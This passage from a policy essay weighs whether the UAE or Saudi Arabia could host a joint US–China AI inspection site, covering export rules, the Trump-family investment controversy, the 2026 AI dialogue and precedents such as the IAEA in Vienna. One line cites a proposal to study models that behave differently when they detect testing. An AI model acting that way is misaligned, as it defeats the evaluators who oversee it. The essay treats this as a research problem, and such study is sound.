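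The change also helps American companies, which make up eight of the ten on the approved list and no longer have to wait months for licences to equip their Emirati data centres. BIS expects the whole rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, although a single application can cover a very large shipment. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the change would strengthen AI security and called some commentary on it inaccurate.

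Critics doubt that military help is a good reason to relax chip controls. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE had been a great partner against Iran but had not necessarily shown that it could keep a data centre secure. His distinction is sound, because shooting down missiles does not show that a country can stop spies. It applies even more strongly to a site holding both powers' secrets, which would have to be protected from Chinese and American spies. Other critics object to building so much advanced computing power outside the United States at all.

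The most politically damaging criticism concerns the Trump family's business. Four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the family had recently started. Trump's financial disclosures for 2025 include $263 million from the sale of the stake, according to the Journal. Sheikh Tahnoon also controls G42, which gained the right to buy chips without a licence.

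Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said at the House hearing that it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Kessler told the committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with members of the Trump family or World Liberty executives. His answer does not cover conversations that others in the administration may have had.

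Neither the Journal nor EnterpriseAM reports direct evidence that the administration issued the rule in return for the investment. There are other plausible explanations: the UAE had been asking for chips since the Biden years, had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in America and had just fought in an American war. The payment is still a serious problem, because it gave the president a large private benefit from a man with a strong interest in his decisions. It also gives Beijing grounds to suspect that private deals could influence how Washington treats a Gulf host.

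Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and have promised to investigate the administration's chip exports. Shortly before the election, Soliman told EnterpriseAM that he did not expect a full reversal of AI cooperation with the Gulf, because American cloud companies and the Gulf states now depended on each other. He may be right about the American companies in the UAE, whose approvals have no end date. G42 is more exposed because its approval expires about three months after the new Congress meets. The approval will lapse unless BIS extends it, and BIS would have to defend that decision.

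## Late 2026: the US–China talks and whether each side would accept a Gulf site

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. By the end of November 2026, neither appeared to have publicly proposed inspections, a limit on training or a site in a third country, so there would be nothing yet to verify at a Gulf site. The talks still give some idea of what the two governments might later want to check and who would have to approve the site.

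### The September agreements

In Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to new talks on AI safety. Former officials expected the talks to teach Washington about China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The first session took place in September during a round of trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* credits the dialogue to meetings between Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. Economic officials therefore seem to be leading the talks, although inspections would also need the consent of armed forces and intelligence agencies.

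Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It also announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Chinese statements still call the technology AI. This difference is harmless in a dialogue, but an inspection agreement would need one text with the same definitions for both sides.

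The incident channel has the clearest practical use. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who found it unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion was not a deliberate attack if AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Stephen Wu, an investor also quoted there, asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who is at each end of the line.

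On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to next compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the incident channel, but VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that he did not say whether it was working. Comparing methods requires much less of a government than inspection does. China can explain how it tests a model without letting American officials see the model or confirm that anyone ran the test.

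### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

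American officials made stronger claims the next day. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should never launch a major military action on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would cover or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same week, he had told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

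That remark comes from VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which also found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Volny.centrum.cz) says the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control but no limits on military systems. The report also describes a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the new agreement (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

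A verification site in Abu Dhabi could check a model, but it could not find out whether an officer had approved a particular strike. The "guardrails" are a better candidate for verification there because they could eventually include a limit on training, but so far they are only a phrase. When the presidents next meet, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, they also have tariffs and a trade truce to settle.

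American specialists expect modest results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he suggested at a Brookings event in October that the two sides begin by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace preferred technical exchanges, for example on how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Such work might eventually need a shared laboratory, but engineers could begin it in ordinary meetings.

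### What Beijing has said

No Chinese official appears to have commented publicly on whether a Gulf state could host AI inspections, or on the Abu Dhabi campus as a possible site. Beijing's view has to be inferred from its statements on American chips, export rules and arms control.

Chinese regulators have said they do not trust Nvidia's hardware. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The complaint may have been partly meant to encourage Chinese buyers to choose Huawei, but the same government would find it awkward to accept a verdict produced on Nvidia chips that its own engineers had not examined.

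China's commerce ministry has also challenged the conditions that Gulf companies accepted. After BIS warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's Ascend chips in May 2025, the ministry replied that anyone helping to enforce the measure might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A Gulf host that excluded Ascend chips from a joint site to satisfy Washington could in theory face Chinese penalties. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the ministry again threatened countermeasures, over the new American restrictions on renting chips abroad.

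Chinese scholars doubt the talks will change much. Cui Fan, a trade specialist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent's remarks support this view, since he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that summits would not alter America's choice to compete.

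The same Global Times article calls three-way nuclear negotiations with the United States and Russia neither fair nor realistic, because China has a much smaller arsenal. Beijing might object to a cap on compute for a similar reason, because the cap could lock in the American lead. That objection would be weaker if the cap applied to the size of a single training run, because it would constrain the leader first. China does accept foreign inspectors when the rules apply to everyone. It has admitted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention and has a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covering some civilian nuclear sites.

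China may also want to host the institution itself. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its preliminary choice of headquarters. That proposal was for cooperation rather than inspection, but it suggests that Beijing would not automatically look abroad for a host.

### The six tests in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

The table applies the six tests for a host. The Washington columns draw on American rules and conduct, while the Beijing columns are inferences.

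| Test | UAE: Washington | UAE: Beijing (inferred) | Saudi Arabia: Washington | Saudi Arabia: Beijing (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Would want to vet Chinese inspectors | Doubtful in a dispute | Would want to vet Chinese inspectors | Doubtful in a dispute |
| Hardware both can examine | Possible, but Chinese access needs permission | Fails without a US waiver | Possible, but Chinese access needs permission | Fails without a US waiver |
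| Freedom from cut-off | Little to fear with US chips | Fails unless the site stores spares | Little to fear with US chips | Fails unless the site stores spares |
| Protection from host spying | Probably acceptable | Probably fails | Uncertain because of Huawei | Doubtful, but better than the UAE |
| Physical safety | Weak after the March strikes | Weak after the March strikes | Exposed to Iran | Exposed to Iran |
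| Agreed exit | Needs a treaty | Needs a treaty and outside backup | Needs a treaty | Needs a treaty and outside backup |

Washington has good reason to prefer the UAE. The country fought beside American forces, its government can buy AI chips without a licence, and a BIS officer already works there with local authorities. American officials would still worry about giving a Chinese team a permanent office near a huge American-equipped campus. They would probably insist on a building well away from the campus and from Al Dhafra, the air base near Abu Dhabi that hosts American forces.

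Trump added another uncertainty on 20 November, when he told reporters that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. A literal ban could disrupt the Abu Dhabi campus, but it would matter less to a verification site that an Emirati ministry owned. His remark is also hard to reconcile with the July rule, which lets eight American companies bring chips to the UAE with no end date.

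Beijing has seen the UAE stop a Chinese project at American request. In 2021, American intelligence agencies suspected that China was building a secret military facility at Khalifa Port, near Abu Dhabi. That December, Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the Emirati president, said work had stopped because of American concerns, although the Emirati government did not agree that the facility was military. Even if the UAE acted reasonably, a Chinese negotiator would have to ask what would stop it from shutting down a verification site for the same reason.

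The UAE has also invested in the companies that China would want to check. MGX could lose a great deal of money if OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI were found to have broken a treaty. Lunate's ByteDance shares give Abu Dhabi a smaller interest on the Chinese side. These investments are a good reason to keep the host from ever handling the evidence. With that safeguard, they need not corrupt an inspection.

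Beijing might find Saudi Arabia somewhat more acceptable. Huawei runs a cloud region in Riyadh, and China brokered the agreement that restored Saudi relations with Iran in March 2023. In the 1980s the kingdom secretly bought Chinese ballistic missiles, which Washington discovered only in 1988. That history suggests Riyadh can keep dealings with China secret from its main ally, which would reassure Beijing and worry Washington. The two powers could therefore rank the Gulf states in opposite orders.

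### The case for a Gulf site

Both powers have a lot to lose in the Gulf. American companies depend on Gulf money and are installing chips there, while China buys the region's oil and sells it telecoms and cloud services. If a host treated one side's inspectors badly, their government could retaliate against something the host values. Saudi Arabia would have more to fear from losing a major oil customer than Switzerland would from losing Chinese trade in any one sector.

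Gulf governments also have recent experience of bringing rivals together. American and Russian ministers met in Riyadh in February 2025 to discuss the war in Ukraine, and the UAE has mediated several prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine. The Gulf states were useful mediators because both sides would talk to them, even though they were American partners.

Washington can veto any site that uses American chips, even in a neutral country, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse to license the equipment. This is the strongest argument for the Gulf, since a US ally that also trades heavily with China might be the only kind of host both governments would accept. Beijing could accept such a host without trusting it very much if Chinese engineers had examined the machines, Chinese guards helped to watch the doors and the records stayed encrypted.

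But hosting negotiators is weak evidence that a Gulf state could host a verification site. The diplomats in Riyadh took their papers home, and if Russia had found the Saudis biased, it could have asked for another city next time and lost little. A verification site would contain training records and equipment that both teams had spent months examining. If one government stopped the work by cancelling a licence or refusing a repair, the other could not simply continue it elsewhere.

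Stored spares would protect a small site if Washington refused to supply more chips, but Washington could still forbid American companies to service the machines, or declare that their use had changed and now needed permission. The Emirati or Saudi government would then have to choose between helping China finish an inspection and keeping its chip supply for everything else. After G42's divestment from China and the halt to construction at Khalifa Port, Beijing would probably expect the UAE to choose the chips.

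### Two earlier neutral hosts

Austria became acceptable to both Cold War blocs through a settlement that both had signed. In May 1955 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France agreed to end their occupation. That October, Austria passed a constitutional law declaring permanent neutrality and promising not to join military alliances or allow foreign bases. Two years later, the IAEA's members chose Vienna as their headquarters. Austria was economically close to the West, but neither bloc had soldiers there and both had an interest in preserving the settlement.

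The headquarters agreement of December 1957 put the site under the agency's control. Austrian officials need the director general's consent to enter it on official business. Most inspections take place in other countries, so Austria never had to host the nuclear plants the agency inspected.

Austria hosts some of the evidence from nuclear inspections. IAEA laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, analyse samples that inspectors collect from nuclear facilities. The agency hides the origin of environmental samples behind codes and also uses laboratories in other countries, so it does not have to rely on one host or one set of technicians. Several countries make the instruments these laboratories need. A Gulf site could copy the codes and use a second laboratory, but it would have far fewer chip suppliers to choose from.

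The UAE cannot easily become a neutral state like Austria. It would have to give up its defence ties and send foreign forces away. It has no apparent wish to do this, and doing so would remove Washington's reason for trusting it. A treaty could instead make the data centre neutral while leaving the UAE's defence ties in place. This would protect access and property, but Beijing would still not know what Emirati intelligence officers were sharing with their American colleagues.

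The Korean armistice of July 1953 is a less successful precedent, and China was a party to it. It restricted both sides from bringing in more troops or weapons and set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to monitor compliance. It defined neutral nations simply as those whose combat forces had not fought in Korea. The American-led United Nations Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, while the North Korean and Chinese commanders chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both in the Soviet bloc.

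Inspection teams were to watch five ports of entry on each side. The two camps soon accused each other of cheating, and the United Nations Command argued that weapons were reaching the North outside the teams' view. In 1956 it ended the inspections in the South, and those in the North stopped too. Letting each side choose friendly inspectors had got the teams into place, but it could not make the inspectors agree or stop one party from shutting the system down.

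The UAE would count as neutral between the United States and China under the Korean armistice's definition, since it has fought neither. But China accepted that definition when each side chose some of the neutral countries, and it might be less willing to accept an American partner as the only host.

### Other places to put the site

| Test | Matching sites in the US and China | Switzerland | Singapore | Paired sites abroad |
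|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Each side can answer obstruction in kind | Good | Good | Each side has a friendlier host |
| Hardware both can examine | Needs permission from both | Needs US permission | Needs US permission | Needs US permission at both |
| Freedom from cut-off | Poor, but mutual | US can stop supply | US can stop supply | Better if the sites use different chips |
| Protection from host spying | Secrets can stay at home | Better than an ally | Mixed | More places to protect |
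| Physical safety | Good | Good | Good | An attack on one leaves the other |
| Agreed exit | Simple, because each keeps its records | Needs a treaty | Needs a treaty | Needs two linked treaties |

With matching sites, the United States would check its own training records in a building on American soil with Chinese inspectors present, and China would do the same at home with American inspectors. Neither would have to send its secrets abroad. But each country would host its own inspection, so the visiting inspectors would have to guard against a government that controlled the power supply, the walls and the street outside.

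Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Magna, Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 people there to monitor what left the plant, and the arrangement lasted until 2001, ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed. The inspectors were looking for missiles, which are easier to recognise than forbidden training. But each government also knew that if it blocked the other's inspectors, its own would be blocked in return, a deterrent that a single site in Abu Dhabi lacks.

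Switzerland has no alliance with either power, and Geneva hosted the first official US–China talks on AI in May 2024. Beijing would have less reason to suspect Swiss security services than the UAE's. But other countries may stop accepting Switzerland's neutrality, as Russia did after the Swiss adopted European sanctions in 2022. American and Russian officials then planned their next nuclear treaty meeting for Cairo. Washington also left Switzerland out of the 18 close partners it trusted most with chips in the 2025 diffusion rule.

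**Singapore** is used to dealing with both powers and hosted Trump's meeting with the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un in 2018. But its role in the chip trade has become a liability. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to ship covered AI chips there unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States, in which case the recipient must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A joint US–Chinese body would not qualify for that exemption. The licensing rules now make it easier for an Emirati ministry to get these chips than for a Singaporean one.

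The two governments could use paired sites, with Washington choosing one host country, Beijing choosing another, and both sites running the same checks. The UAE would be a plausible American choice. Beijing might prefer Kazakhstan, which already stores a reserve of low-enriched uranium for the IAEA. The agency owns that uranium and made transit agreements with Russia and China so that the fuel could leave the country. A treaty could copy both provisions for chips, with an international body owning them and transit agreements allowing their removal.

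If a result counted only when the two sites agreed, a biased host could not clear a guilty state by itself. It could still cause a dispute by reporting a false breach, so the treaty would need a procedure for repeating the test. Sending records to both sites would also increase the risk of a leak. If each site had an independent 10% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one did would be 19%. Sending only a few coded samples to the second site would reduce the harm from a leak there.

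Matching sites look easier for a first agreement than a site in any third country, because no host would have to resist pressure from a superpower. Each government would have to admit foreign inspectors at home, but the Oxford design requires that even with a neutral site. A Gulf site makes more sense as one of a pair than as the only place where China could check an American claim.

### What would have to change

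The site would need an American licence waiver, and the November rule on remote access gives some idea of how large. The rule requires a licence when a data centre gives companies headquartered in China, or owned by a parent there, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This BIS measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 200 to 300 GB300s.

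A hall with 350 GB300s could therefore exceed the limit if all its computing counted as work for a Chinese company, but one with 350 H100s would not. A government inspectorate may not count as a "company" under the rule, but other American controls on Chinese users would still apply. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, so a host could not equip an ordinary American data centre and quietly give Chinese users access later.

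BIS will review licence applications under the rule case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes. BIS could therefore grant a licence for a verification site, but Congress might have to approve a lasting waiver if the pending limits on remote access become law.

The American officials who could offer an exception to the November rule may already be in the talks. According to Katten, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS issued it. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads on relations with China, so he could in principle offer an exception. There is no sign that he has considered doing so, and the day after the Shenzhen meeting he praised the new limits on remote access.

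If the two sides jointly bought chips from a source they both accept, neither government could supply specially altered machines. Suppose their teams bought 400 H100s on the open market and someone had tampered with 20 of them. If the teams took apart 50 chosen at random, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one was altered. The destroyed chips would cost about $1.6 million at the price implied by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

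That calculation assumes the teams would recognise the alteration when they saw it. Random buying also doesn't protect against a flaw that the manufacturer built into every chip. The site could reduce that danger by repeating some tests on Huawei chips, if Washington authorised them. To avoid detection, a hidden function in Nvidia's hardware would then have to produce the same false answer as one in Huawei's, which is unlikely unless the two designs share a weakness.

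The site would have to be a treaty zone outside the host's normal chain of command. The Emirati or Saudi government would have to hand control of the building to a joint body, as Austria did with the IAEA, and accept guards from both powers inside it. It would also have to promise not to share anything it learned about the site with its American partners. China could not verify that promise directly, so the site would have to be designed so that the host had very little to share. The host might keep control of the outer fence, air defences and electricity supply, with batteries inside the building for an orderly shutdown if the power failed.

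Washington would need to sign the treaty as well. Otherwise it could tell a Gulf government to close the site without breaking any promise of its own. The treaty could also make an unexplained closure grounds for moving the tests to a backup site at once.

The two governments could try the arrangement long before they agreed to limit anything. Engineers from both countries could test an open-weight Chinese model and an open-weight American one in the same hall, then see whether the two teams got the same results. The weights are already public, so a leak would do little harm. These tests would suit the exchanges on testing that Sheehan proposes, and because MBZUAI publishes its models' training data and code, the engineers would also have a training run to practise on. The first exercise could use Cerebras or Nvidia chips that the university's partners already operate, but Chinese engineers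 would need American permission to do anything beyond using the machines and reading the results.
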